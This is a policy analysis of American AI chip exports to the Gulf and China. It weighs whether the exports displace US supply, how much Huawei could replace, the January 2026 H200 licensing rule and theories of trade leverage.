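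### From computing power to national power

All of these methods use computing power as a proxy for relative power. IFP gives three reasons why a lead in computing power should matter: a country can train better models, support more AI companies, and run more copies of its models or let them reason for longer. If AI systems increasingly do AI research themselves, the third advantage could also help the country train better models. These are good reasons to expect a state with seven times its rival's computing power to do better, but they don't show how much better.

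More computing power doesn't always produce a proportionally better model. According to Stanford HAI, the open model OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matched Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, mainly because its developers chose their training data carefully. Revenue doesn't closely track computing power either, because it also depends on prices, customers and management. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI, although China as a whole has about a seventh of America's computing power.

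Political scientists' best-known older measure of national power, the Composite Index of National Capability, combines population, urban population, steel production, energy use, military spending and the number of soldiers. It ranked the Soviet Union above the United States in the 1970s and 1980s, although the Soviet economy was much smaller and falling behind in electronics. Michael Beckley argued in 2018 that such totals measure a state's resources without subtracting the cost of feeding, policing and defending the country. For example, China had the world's largest economy in the early nineteenth century but lost the First Opium War to Britain.

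Like a country's total steel output, its total number of AI chips is a poor measure of military strength on its own. The military value of a chip depends on whether the armed forces have useful data, software they trust and weapons that can use the results. A few thousand chips in an Emirati drone programme could alter the balance with a neighbour, while 400,000 used to answer questions from American companies' customers might add almost nothing to the UAE's military strength.

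## Whether exported chips reduce the supplier's own computing power

Supporters of the Gulf deals usually assume that exported chips add to the computing power American companies can use. Critics assume that the chips would otherwise have gone into American data centres. Supporters can be right when a shortage of buildings, permits or electricity limits how many chips can run in the United States, and critics can be right when chips themselves are in short supply.

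Making the chips also takes several scarce inputs. TSMC makes the processor on a silicon wafer. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Advanced packaging, which TSMC also dominates, joins the two. A memory shortage therefore limits how many chips can be finished, even when spare wafers are available.

Suppose American companies can get 100 chips this year, and a deal sends 30 of them to the Gulf. How many chips American data centres lose depends on how many they could have powered.

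| Chips that American sites can power | Running at home without the deal | Running at home with the deal | Running in total with the deal | Share of the 30 displaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 60 | 90 | None |
| 80 | 80 | 70 | 100 | One third |
| 100 or more | 100 | 70 | 100 | All |

Building abroad adds capacity if power is the bottleneck, but only moves it if chips are. The table is simplified, since companies would not leave 40 chips in storage for long. They would cancel orders, and Nvidia would sell to another buyer, perhaps in a third country.

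### The Institute for Progress study

The most detailed study of displacement is about China. A January 2026 US rule required sellers of H200 chips to China to certify that American customers would not lose supply. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) proposed two tests for checking this, one for chips already in stock and one for chips not yet made.

Nvidia had about 700,000 unsold H200s in late 2025. Selling one to China takes a chip from American buyers only if one of those buyers would have paid the same price. The public evidence on this is mixed. Recorded sales of the H100 and H200 fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the fourth quarter of 2025, which suggests that few buyers still wanted them. But the price of renting an H200 rose from about $3.20 to $4.00 an hour during 2025, even though older chips normally get cheaper. The reported price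 for China, $27,000, was below American online prices but well above what some large customers were paying. IFP found only weak evidence that selling unsold chips to China displaces American purchases, and thought officials would need private order data to settle the question.

Producing more chips for export leaves fewer for American buyers if both sets of chips need the same input, that input is scarce, and it would otherwise have gone into chips for American buyers. IFP judged it highly likely that all three conditions held in 2026.

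- **Shared inputs.** The H200 uses the same eight-layer memory stacks as the B200, a newer Nvidia chip, so Nvidia can move stacks from one to the other without asking its suppliers. TSMC also makes the H200 with 85 to 90 percent of the same tools as the next generation of chips.
- **Scarcity.** TSMC's chief executive said in November 2025 that demand for its 3-nanometre production, which makes the newest AI chips, was three times capacity. All three memory makers had sold out for 2026, and Micron could meet only half to two-thirds of its customers' demand. Packaging was oversubscribed until at least the middle of the year.
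- **Alternative use.** Nvidia reportedly made about 250,000 H200s for China in early 2026, then stopped in March while it waited for Beijing to approve the imports. It used the capacity to make its next generation, Vera Rubin, for American customers. This is unusually direct evidence that the two compete.

IFP then estimated the size of the loss. An H200 uses six memory stacks and a B200 uses eight, so each H200 takes the memory of three-quarters of a B200. In 8-bit arithmetic, a B200 performs about 4,500 trillion operations per second and an H200 about 1,979 trillion. The computing power that America gives up for each unit China gains is therefore

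(6/8) × 4,500 / 1,979 ≈ 1.7

IFP presents this figure as a maximum because it assumes that the supply of memory cannot grow. It also assumes that every B200 would have gone to an American customer. If only three-quarters had, the figure would be about 1.3, which would still be a bad exchange.

### What carries over to the Gulf

IFP did not study Gulf orders, but its three conditions apply to any chip. A GB300 for Abu Dhabi needs the same inputs as a GB300 for Virginia, so the first condition holds. The 1.7 penalty does not apply, because it comes from using scarce memory in an older, less efficient chip. At worst, America gives up one unit of computing power for each unit it exports.

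Epoch AI's country shares offer a rough guide to the third condition. If Nvidia reallocated the Gulf's chips in line with those shares, about three-quarters would go to American data centres, and possibly more, since the big American cloud companies are Nvidia's largest customers. At that rate of displacement, the ratio formula implies that the Qatar deal would shrink the American lead over China even if no chips leaked, because it reserves only two-thirds of its chips for American-operated data centres. It also implies that the preliminary UAE terms, which reserve four-fifths for American companies, would slightly increase the lead.

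The amounts licensed so far are small. The 70,000 GB300s that Washington authorised for G42 and Humain in November 2025 equal about 2 percent of the 3.6 million Blackwell chips that Nvidia reportedly had on order late that year. The UAE's full 500,000 chips a year would equal about 14 percent of that order total, enough to delay some American projects noticeably.

The United States would lose the least computing power by exporting older chips that its own companies no longer want. But the Gulf governments have negotiated for the newest chips, which are also the scarcest.

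### Chips and memory in late 2026

The shortage has continued. TSMC told investors in October 2026 that it saw no sign of weakening demand and expected supply to be tighter in 2027, according to the Korean journalist 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"*. The company said that demand exceeded supply even after it had checked its customers' finances, data centre construction and access to power. These checks matter because orders for chips that customers could not power would exaggerate the shortage. TSMC's chairman was less definite about the future, saying he could not tell whether the gap between supply and demand would widen or narrow, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

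TSMC is building quickly, but new factories take years. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026) reported that the company plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026 and has nearly 25 projects under way. Its second Arizona factory should start production in the third quarter of 2027, and a newly announced 3-nanometre factory in Taiwan should follow in the first half of 2028. Even if Gulf orders help to justify more capacity, chips delivered before new factories open will mostly come from production that other customers also want.

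The memory shortage may last even longer. SK Hynix, the largest maker of HBM, expects it to last through 2030, and long-term agreements already cover more than half of the company's capacity for 2027 and 2028, according to Nam (2026) in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*. The company told analysts that customers wanted more than twice what it could supply. 董 (2026) reported in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* that its memory was effectively sold out through 2029, counting orders still under negotiation.

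These companies profit when customers believe in a shortage, and worried customers may order more than they need. But SK Hynix's agreements usually run for five years and include deposits, which makes overordering expensive. Nam also reports an operating margin of 80 percent, which is hard to explain without a real shortage.

According to 董, however, some customers are switching from twelve-layer memory stacks to eight-layer ones to build more AI chips from the same amount of memory. IFP's assumption of fixed memory supply therefore somewhat overstates how many chips each export displaces.

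### Electricity and permits

Gillett (2026), in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*, argues that the United States has enough electricity for its data centres but struggles to deliver it where they need it. Power plants that joined the grid in 2023 had taken five years on average to connect, compared with less than two in the early 2000s, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Large transformers take more than two years to arrive. Many companies avoid the wait by burning gas on site, but GE Vernova, a leading maker of gas turbines, is sold out through 2028.

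Developers are also becoming less able to count on getting permits. So far they have been able to choose US states that welcome data centres, but legislators in Virginia, Georgia and Oklahoma have proposed bills that would block new ones.

In *Global Compute and National Security*, a CNAS paper, Egan (2025) cites these limits to argue for building with partners abroad. She would keep frontier training in the United States and its closest allies and give other partners enough computing power for less advanced work. This approach makes the most sense if American companies have more chips than they can power.

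Microsoft has complained of both shortages. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company's biggest problem was power, not a glut of computing, while its executives said in January 2026 that demand for its cloud exceeded supply. A large company can have more chips than it can power at one site and too few chips to use the available power at another.

Evidence from late 2026 suggests that chips and memory are a tighter limit overall than power. TSMC's demand estimates already allow for power constraints, and SK Hynix told investors that the power cloud companies had secured had more than doubled in a year. Both companies sell components, so they have an interest in saying that power won't hold their customers back. But memory contracts and profits support their claims, and there is no comparably good evidence that large numbers of American chips are idle. If this is right, American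 data centres could have used most of the chips that go to the Gulf in the next year or two.

The Gulf's electricity supply is also limited. The UAE can direct its state-owned utilities to serve AI projects first, which few democracies can do. But all the Gulf countries together generated only about 800 terawatt-hours in 2023, less than a fifth of the American total. The full 5-gigawatt campus would use more than 5 percent of the Gulf's generation.

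### Carnegie's data-centre model

The Carnegie model of a 100-megawatt data centre, which ranked the UAE just ahead of the United States, also gives an idea of how much sooner the Gulf could get chips running. It also covers Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea and Britain. For each country, Phillips-Robins and colleagues subtracted the estimated costs of Nvidia GB200 chips, construction, power, staff and taxes from the income. They assumed that an hour on a new chip sells for $10, that customers use 70 percent of the available hours, and that the owner replaces the chips every four years. They also discounted future money by about 6 percent a year, so later income is worth less.

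Each country's result is the average of two scenarios, one where the data centre runs on gas generators until it gets a grid connection and one where it waits for the grid. In the United States, the estimated time until the first chips run is 18 months with gas and 30 months without, an average of 24, compared with 22 in the UAE. The average is 34 months in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany.

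An American data centre in the model is worth about $10 billion over its life. The table lists how much of that value it would lose if conditions changed.

| Change | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $550 million |
| Electricity prices double | $441 million |
| Typical state tax incentives end | $338 million |
| Three-month delay | $178 million |
| 20 percent tariff on servers, with buyers paying 60 percent of it | $172 million |

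Delay is expensive because it postpones nearly all of a developer's income, while electricity is a small expense. Fast access to power is therefore worth more to a developer than cheap power.

The UAE ranks first and the United States second, followed by Finland, Canada, India and Germany. The United States would fall to fifth if its projects took a year longer, and would overtake the UAE if they took nine months less.

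The UAE's lead over the United States in build times is too small to support a firm conclusion. The estimates are partly judgement, and the researchers have only moderate-to-low confidence in those outside the United States. The recent American projects they examined averaged 13 months with on-site power and 25 with grid power, but they added about five months to each figure because queues were growing and their sample probably favoured fast projects. Without that adjustment, the American average would be 19 months, three months faster than the UAE.

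The model also assumes that computing sells for the same price everywhere. A 5 percent rise in revenue adds about 8.5 percent to a data centre's value, so the UAE's lead of 3.5 percent would disappear if its customers paid about 2 percent less than America's. Customers might well want that discount if they considered their work less secure there. The build times leave out early planning and land permits, which are hard to compare between countries.

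Because the model discounts by whole years, it can misstate the cost of a delay of a few months, so it is hard to say how much of the UAE's lead comes from speed. The table implies that two months would be worth roughly $90 million to $120 million, only about a third of the UAE's lead of some $350 million. Taxes and other costs may matter more than the researchers' emphasis on speed suggests.

The model estimates where a company would earn most from one data centre. It assumes that the chips are available, so it can't show whether building there leaves fewer for others. But its build times weaken the supporters' argument. If a typical project starts only two months sooner in Abu Dhabi than in the United States, moving it there adds very little computing. The Gulf would add much more if American companies ran out of quick sites at home and had to choose between Abu Dhabi and a wait of several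 years. That could happen if more US states restrict data centres or turbines stay scarce.

### Bills to put American buyers first

Some members of Congress want to address displacement by law. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, led the best-known attempt, the GAIN AI Act of 2025, which would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them abroad. Brad Carson is the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a lobby group that supported the bill. In a statement in ARI's *Senate NDAA includes US first AI chip sales provision*, he argued that "every advanced chip sold abroad is a chip the U.S. can't use". This assumes full displacement, as in the last row of the table of 100 chips.

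Accounts differ on whether the bill would have covered the Gulf. In September 2025, Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators want Nvidia to give American buyers first option* described it as putting American buyers ahead even of allies. By December, the outlet's *Nvidia lobbies White House and wins loosened AI GPU export control* described a narrower priority over buyers in China and other countries under arms restrictions. That version would probably not have affected Emirati or Saudi orders, since neither country is under an American arms embargo.

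Microsoft supported the bill, while Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed it, according to Briefly, a news digest. The split follows commercial interest, since Microsoft buys chips and would have moved up the queue for them. Nvidia replied that it never deprived American customers to serve the rest of the world. That claim is hard to reconcile with March 2026, when it moved capacity from Chinese orders to American ones and its chief executive said of customer demand that "we are going to be short".

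CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* argued that the bill would restrict even older chips that posed no threat to national security. David Sacks urged Senate Republicans to drop it, and the administration worried that the bill would undermine its plan to spread American chips around the world, according to Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act*.

The Senate included the chip bill in its version of the annual defence bill, but the House did not. In December 2025, Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025) reported that the chip bill would not be in the final text, and it did not become law. The supply test in the January 2026 rule revived part of the idea, but only for sales to China.

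In July 2026, Senator Jim Banks got another bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, added to the Senate's next defence bill. IFP counts the Act among efforts to put American buyers first. According to his *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), it would write into law President Trump's limits on selling the most advanced chips to foreign adversaries. By that description, it would not restrict sales to the Gulf.

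The effects of a priority rule that did cover the Gulf would depend on whether American companies were short of electricity or chips. If they were short of electricity, they would turn down many of the chips and the exports could go ahead. If they were short of chips, they might take nearly all of them, and the rule would work almost like an export ban. Companies short of electricity might also accept chips they could not yet power, to keep them from competitors.

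Congress would also have to decide who counts as an American buyer. The January rule protects customers who use chips in the United States, which leaves out some purchases by American companies. IFP suggests that chips abroad might qualify if they serve American users over a network. Under a similar test, Microsoft's chips in Abu Dhabi could count as American supply when answering queries from Chicago and as exports when answering queries from Dubai.

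## Whether China would fill the gap

Supporters of the Gulf deals predict that if the United States refuses to sell a country AI chips, China will sell them instead. China would have to make enough chips and allow their export while its own companies are short of them, and the buyer would have to accept them. So far Huawei has offered only a few thousand chips abroad at a time. Chinese companies compete much more strongly in AI models and cloud services, which a customer can use alongside American chips.

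### How many chips China can make

*China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, gives a detailed public estimate. It multiplies each chip's total processing performance by the number produced, using Nvidia's and Huawei's published roadmaps. The median case follows the highest public forecasts of Huawei's 2025 output and assumes further growth. The aggressive case doubles the median case.

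| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| Huawei chips, aggressive case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Nvidia chips | 4.5 million | 6.75 million | 10.1 million |
| Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's, aggressive case | 5% | 4% | 2% |

In the median case, Huawei produces less than 3 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. That figure falls to 1 percent by 2027 even though Huawei's output grows fivefold, because Nvidia's chips improve much faster. Export controls on chipmaking tools have kept Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, at roughly the level of technology used to make Nvidia's best chip of 2020. By Huawei's own specifications, the Ascend 950 series of 2026 has less processing power than the earlier Ascend 910C.

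McGuire favours strict export controls, but his aggressive case is generous to Huawei. The US Commerce Department expected China to make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025, and people familiar with Huawei's plans expected 300,000 to 400,000. SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could get up to 1.5 million dies, the pieces of silicon in a finished chip, but only enough high-bandwidth memory for 200,000 to 300,000 chips. McGuire leaves out smaller Chinese makers such as Cambricon, which might add about an eighth to Huawei's total, and Google, whose chips would add about a third to Nvidia's.

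Estimates for 2026 differ more. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei aimed to make about 600,000 910Cs the following year, which in McGuire's median case would equal about 400,000 H200s. IFP's estimate is much lower. It puts a million H200s at about four times China's 2026 output, which implies that all of China's output would equal about 250,000 H200s.

Huawei's progress since then has been mixed. In September 2026 it announced that the Ascend 960DT would go on sale in the first quarter of 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). That is three quarters earlier than planned, according to Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026). McGuire had expected no Huawei chip to beat the H200 before the end of 2027. Huawei says each generation has twice the computing power of the last. Even if all four million chips in the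 aggressive case for 2027 were 960s instead of 950s, Huawei would reach only about 4 percent of Nvidia's total.

Huawei also can't meet demand at home. According to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), the company raised the price of the Ascend 950DT by 60 percent and told customers components were scarce. American controls have cut it off from the latest memory made by SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Huawei now designs its own memory but has disclosed little about how much it can produce.

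Charlie Chan, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, argues that the effective gap with Nvidia is narrowing because Huawei links many weaker chips into one powerful system. By September 2026 Huawei had shipped more than 1,000 of these "supernodes" to over 370 customers. It did not disclose how many chips they contained, but if each had 384, like its CloudMatrix system, the total would be about 384,000, well within McGuire's median case. Linking chips gets more out of Huawei's supply but also uses it up quickly.

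China could replace some of the chips that Washington has licensed for the Gulf, but nothing close to the number the Gulf states have been promised. Even partial replacement would leave far fewer chips for China's own companies. Huawei's 910C has about 80 percent of the H200's total processing performance, and matching one GB300 would take nearly five 910Cs. Replacing the 70,000 GB300s that Washington licensed for G42 and Humain in November 2025 would therefore take about 330,000 of Huawei's chips, a third of its 2026 output in the median case. Replacing the full 500,000 chips a year promised to the UAE would take about 2.4 million, more than Huawei would make in 2026 even in the aggressive case.

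### What Huawei has offered abroad

Chinese companies would probably buy every chip Huawei can make. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times its price a year earlier, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Beijing nevertheless supports a campaign to sell Chinese AI technology abroad. Exporting a few thousand chips for a showcase project would take little from domestic buyers, since DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in one data centre in Inner Mongolia.

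The known offers are all of about that size:

| Date | Market | Offer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Gulf and Southeast Asia | A couple of thousand of Huawei's second-best chips | No completed deal |
| May 2025 | Malaysia | 3,000 Ascend chips by 2026, announced by a deputy minister | Her office withdrew the statement within a day |
| August 2026 | Egypt | 2,008 Ascend chips | Washington prepared a rival bid |
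| September 2026 | Malaysia | Ascend 910Cs for a $494 million project, number unclear | Government leaning towards Huawei |

Huawei has also promoted the 950 series in South Korea and is studying sales in Latin America. But as of August 2026 nobody had confirmed a completed export of Ascend chips, according to Stan's *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (2026). In 2025 Huawei withheld the 910C from foreign buyers because it was making too few.

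Huawei's offer to Egypt was more serious. The company proposed 1,408 of its 950-series chips for training models, plus 600 chips in two clusters for running them, all within twelve months. The Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026) reported that the data centres would serve the armed forces, surveillance and other government work. Stan estimates that the package is equivalent to a few hundred top Nvidia chips. Even so, the State Department tried to put together a competing bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft before President Xi Jinping visited Cairo.

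*Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington* (Lee, 2026) reports that Xi and President Sissi agreed to expand cooperation on AI, but the big technology deal went to the United States. Tanner's *Vodafone, Cassava and Elsewedy Electric form Africa Data Centers Egypt* reports that three companies agreed to build Egypt's first sovereign AI data centre with Nvidia chips. The fate of Huawei's bid is unclear. Egypt still appears to have gained from the competition, because an offer of 2,008 Chinese chips was enough to get American officials to negotiate.

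### Which buyers would accept Chinese chips

Malaysia's government may become the first outside China known to choose Chinese AI chips over American ones. Deccan Chronicle's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026) reported that the government was seriously considering Huawei's chips for a programme to give the country more control over its data. The state-linked company Telekom Malaysia manages the project, according to Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project*. A person familiar with the discussions described the decision as purely commercial, according to Сизов's *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту* (2026).

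Buying Huawei's Ascend chips carries legal and technical risks. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that using certain Ascend models, including the 910C, could violate American export rules, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology and without the necessary licence. A company that also needs Nvidia chips has good reason to heed that warning. Huawei's software is another obstacle. Huawei counts 5,270 monthly active developers for its AI chips, while Nvidia has millions of registered developers, although the two figures measure different things.

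These risks are greatest for the UAE and Saudi Arabia. G42 gave up its Chinese hardware to work with Microsoft, and both countries want large numbers of the newest chips, which Huawei can't supply. If Washington refused to sell to them, they would be more likely to buy fewer chips, rent American computing elsewhere or wait for a friendlier administration than to replace the whole order with Huawei's products.

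A government that wants chips only for its own sensitive services may need a few thousand, which is the quantity Huawei has been offering. China could therefore win a handful of politically important customers long before it could supply a large commercial data centre.

American rules might also push some commercial customers towards Huawei. In November 2026 Washington barred advanced American chips from foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers remotely. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reported that operators would have to certify that they had no such customers or turn to rival chipmakers. The investment bank Jefferies expected the rules to cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue the following year. Many operators in Malaysia or Singapore would have a reason to try Huawei, but the company is very unlikely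 to have enough chips to replace that many Nvidia sales.

### Chinese clouds, loans and models

Chinese companies have more to offer in cloud services. Huawei opened cloud regions in Riyadh in 2023 and Cairo in 2024, and Alibaba runs data centres in Dubai. These facilities can host government websites, databases and ordinary business software without advanced AI chips.

Chinese companies are less able to supply AI computing abroad than general cloud services. In December 2025 McGuire found no evidence that any Chinese company owned and operated a data centre outside China with a large cluster of AI chips. American cloud companies were investing seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors, and Goldman Sachs expected the ratio to reach nine by 2027. A Gulf customer that rents from Alibaba in Dubai may get good general cloud services but would struggle to train a large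 model there.

Cheap finance also gives China an advantage in poorer countries. When Huawei was expanding its telecoms business, Chinese state banks helped its customers pay, and in 2009 the China Development Bank provided a $30 billion credit line for the company and its clients. A similar loan for an AI data centre could matter a great deal in Egypt or Kenya, but would matter much less in Abu Dhabi, which is looking for places to invest its own money.

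China is most competitive in open-weight models, which can run on Nvidia's chips. A customer can buy American chips, put them in an American-operated data centre and run a Chinese model on them. The Emirati K2 Think model, built on Alibaba's Qwen, shows how easily American chips and Chinese models combine. Selling a customer American chips therefore does not guarantee that it will adopt the rest of the American stack.

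Researchers at MIT and Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, found that new Chinese open models accounted for about 17 percent of downloads in the year to August 2025, slightly ahead of American ones. Downloads are a weak measure of use, since a company can download the same model many times or serve millions of people from a single copy.

National figures are scarcer and mostly cover chatbots. Microsoft estimated that DeepSeek's market share in 2025 was highest in Belarus, at 56 percent, followed by Cuba at 49 percent and Russia at 43 percent. It also estimated that use of DeepSeek was two to four times higher in Africa than in other regions. Microsoft competes with DeepSeek, but the pattern is plausible because American services are restricted or unavailable in Belarus, Cuba and Russia. This is the best evidence that China fills a gap when America stays out. However, DeepSeek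 can serve millions of extra users with relatively few chips, so its popularity is weak evidence of whether Huawei could replace an order for 500,000 processors.

How a government adopts a Chinese model also affects how much influence China gains. A ministry that uses DeepSeek's own app sends its questions to servers in China, and DeepSeek can change or withdraw the service. A ministry that runs the model on its own machines avoids both risks, but China still gains some influence because foreign developers who know its models may prefer the next version.

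### The January 2026 rule on H200 sales

While American officials were urging other countries to avoid Chinese hardware, Washington was opening a way to sell American chips to China. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, officials no longer presume that they will deny licences for chips like Nvidia's H200. They now review applications case by case if the chip has a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 meets both limits, but Nvidia's main Blackwell chips do not.

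Sellers must certify that American customers will not lose supply and have an independent American laboratory test the chips before export. Total shipments of a product to China can't exceed half the amount shipped to customers in the United States. Applicants must list any remote users linked to China, Russia, Iran and several other countries.

The easier review covers only exports from the United States to buyers in mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau. To qualify, chips made in Taiwan have to pass through the United States first, where the government collects a 25 percent tariff. Officials still presume they will deny licences to Chinese-owned companies elsewhere, so Alibaba may be able to buy H200s for use in Hangzhou but probably not in Dubai.

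Estimates of how many chips the rule would send to China have differed widely from one another and from what arrived:

| Measure | Number of H200s |
|---|---|
| McGuire's scenario for 2026, written before the rule | 3 million |
| IFP's upper limit under the rule | 1 million |
| American licences for ten companies, at up to 100,000 each | Up to 1 million |
| Total that Beijing might approve, as reported in July 2026 | Fewer than 200,000 |
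| Waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026 | About 600,000 |
| Received by several large Chinese internet companies | About 10,000 each |

*H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports an allowance of 100,000 H200s per company, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. Deliveries had been negligible until the summer (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). Chinese officials told companies they could apply for limited numbers of H200s to train models, but wanted them to run finished models on Chinese chips where possible.

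Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, but in November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said it was no longer shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. The company's next quarterly forecast includes no data-centre revenue from China (Betz, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, 2026).

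At the reported Chinese price of $27,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy about 90,000 H200s, so most of the 600,000 in Hong Kong can't come from that quarter's sales. Nvidia may have sold them earlier, or they may still belong to Nvidia or its distributors. The stockpile figure comes from two unnamed people, so it is less certain than the revenue figure.

### What direct sales do to the case for Gulf deals

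Direct sales to China shrink the American lead in computing power, as IFP's ratio estimates showed. They also strengthen the case for selling to third countries in some ways and weaken it in others.

H200 sales to China make it more likely that China could compete in the Gulf. McGuire warned that a large supply of H200s would let China export its own chips without slowing construction at home. The 600,000 H200s stockpiled in Hong Kong equal about 750,000 Ascend 910Cs in total processing performance, or at least three-quarters of Huawei's projected 2026 output in the median case. If Beijing let them in, Huawei could send tens of thousands of chips abroad and Chinese companies would still have far more computing power than before. Washington would then have helped China compete in the Gulf, which its policy there is meant to prevent.

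Direct sales to China also make it harder for Washington to ask Gulf companies for concessions. American officials want G42 and Humain to avoid Chinese hardware and to keep American chips away from Chinese customers. An Emirati negotiator can reasonably ask why G42 must accept strict limits on its Chinese contacts when ByteDance may buy American chips itself. Washington can answer that it licensed an older chip to China and wants to protect the newest ones, but that answer justifies a narrower set of conditions.

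Supporters of chip sales to China apply the exclusion argument there too, saying that American chips take customers from Huawei. The argument is unpersuasive for now because Huawei sells all the chips it makes and has raised its prices. Most H200s would therefore add to China's computing power without taking much business from Huawei. The argument could become stronger in a few years if Chinese factories catch up with demand.

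These effects have been small so far because Beijing blocked most of the shipments and Nvidia then stopped them. A third-country deal still has a clearer purpose than it would if chips were flowing freely to China. But the January rule remains in place, and Gulf governments know that Washington was willing to sell to China.

### Whether refusing to sell speeds up Chinese self-sufficiency

Nvidia's Jensen Huang long argued that American companies should not give up the Chinese market. The usual objection to export controls is that they force Chinese companies to buy from Huawei, whose revenue pays for better chips. The same reasoning implies that refusing to supply Malaysia or the UAE would give Huawei foreign customers as well.

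Some evidence suggests that China would fill the gap. Export controls helped Huawei become a prominent supplier of AI chips, and DeepSeek has adapted its models to run on Huawei's chips. Huawei now also designs its own memory, and it might have had less reason to do so if it could still buy memory from South Korea. The controls also gave Chinese officials a strong example of the risks of depending on American suppliers.

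Beijing wanted its own chip industry well before the AI chip controls of 2022. It set up a large state investment fund for semiconductors in 2014 and made them a priority of its Made in China 2025 plan the following year. Relaxing the controls has not changed this goal. When Washington allowed H200 sales in 2026, Beijing restricted the imports, even though Chinese companies badly needed computing power. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on better ones from Nvidia.

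This counts against McGuire's view that China's earlier refusal of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better ones. Beijing then got permission to buy a much better chip and still left hundreds of thousands of them in storage. It may be holding out for Blackwells, but a real preference for self-reliance explains its behaviour at least as well.

It also weakens the claim that selling more chips would keep China dependent. Chinese companies still want American products. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent reportedly ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a less powerful Nvidia card that export rules allow, with a combined list price above $35 billion. But their government decides how dependent they may become, and it has protected Huawei's market while letting in some foreign chips for training. The events of 2026 can't show what Beijing would have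 done if Washington had never imposed controls, because the earlier restrictions may have permanently convinced it to limit its dependence on American chips.

Huawei's customers already want more chips than it can make, because advanced manufacturing tools and memory are scarce. Orders from the Gulf would not quickly get it more of either. Over a longer period, reliable foreign demand could help finance new factories and persuade more programmers to learn Huawei's software. A refusal to sell chips to the Gulf would therefore help Huawei most once Chinese production had caught up with Chinese demand.

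## Who holds leverage after the chips are installed

The United States has a strong position before each delivery because China can't supply the Gulf with chips in comparable numbers. Once the chips are in the UAE or Saudi Arabia, American officials can't easily take them back. Leverage, the ability to change another state's behaviour by threatening to withhold something it can't easily replace, then depends on what each side still needs from the other while the chips are running.

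### Three theories of leverage

In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman studied how Nazi Germany used trade to gain influence over its smaller neighbours. He showed that Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's imports and exports in 1938, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2 percent of Germany's. Either country could have stopped the trade, but Bulgaria would have lost far more and had more trouble replacing it. Hirschman concluded that this inequality gives the larger partner power even if it never stops the trade. Exporters who rely on the larger partner also have a reason to lobby their own government for good relations.

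The chip trade between the United States and the United Arab Emirates is unequal. The 35,000 chips licensed for the Emirati company G42 equal about 1 percent of the Blackwell chips that Nvidia reportedly had on order in late 2025, while G42 depends on American companies for nearly all of its advanced chips. Hirschman's theory predicts that American leverage will grow after the chips are installed, as Emirati ministries and companies build services that depend on further deliveries.

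The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman looked at networks instead of pairs of countries. In a 2019 article on "weaponized interdependence", they argued that a state with legal authority over a network's hub can watch what passes through it (the panopticon effect) or cut others off (the chokepoint effect). Their main example was SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks. The US Treasury obtained SWIFT's records after the September 2001 attacks, and SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 under Western pressure. Woodward and Rogoyski apply the theory to AI, where the hub is a handful of products and the cloud services that deliver them. On this theory, American leverage should last as long as users depend on American companies, largely regardless of where the chips are, and it should be greatest where those companies run the machines.

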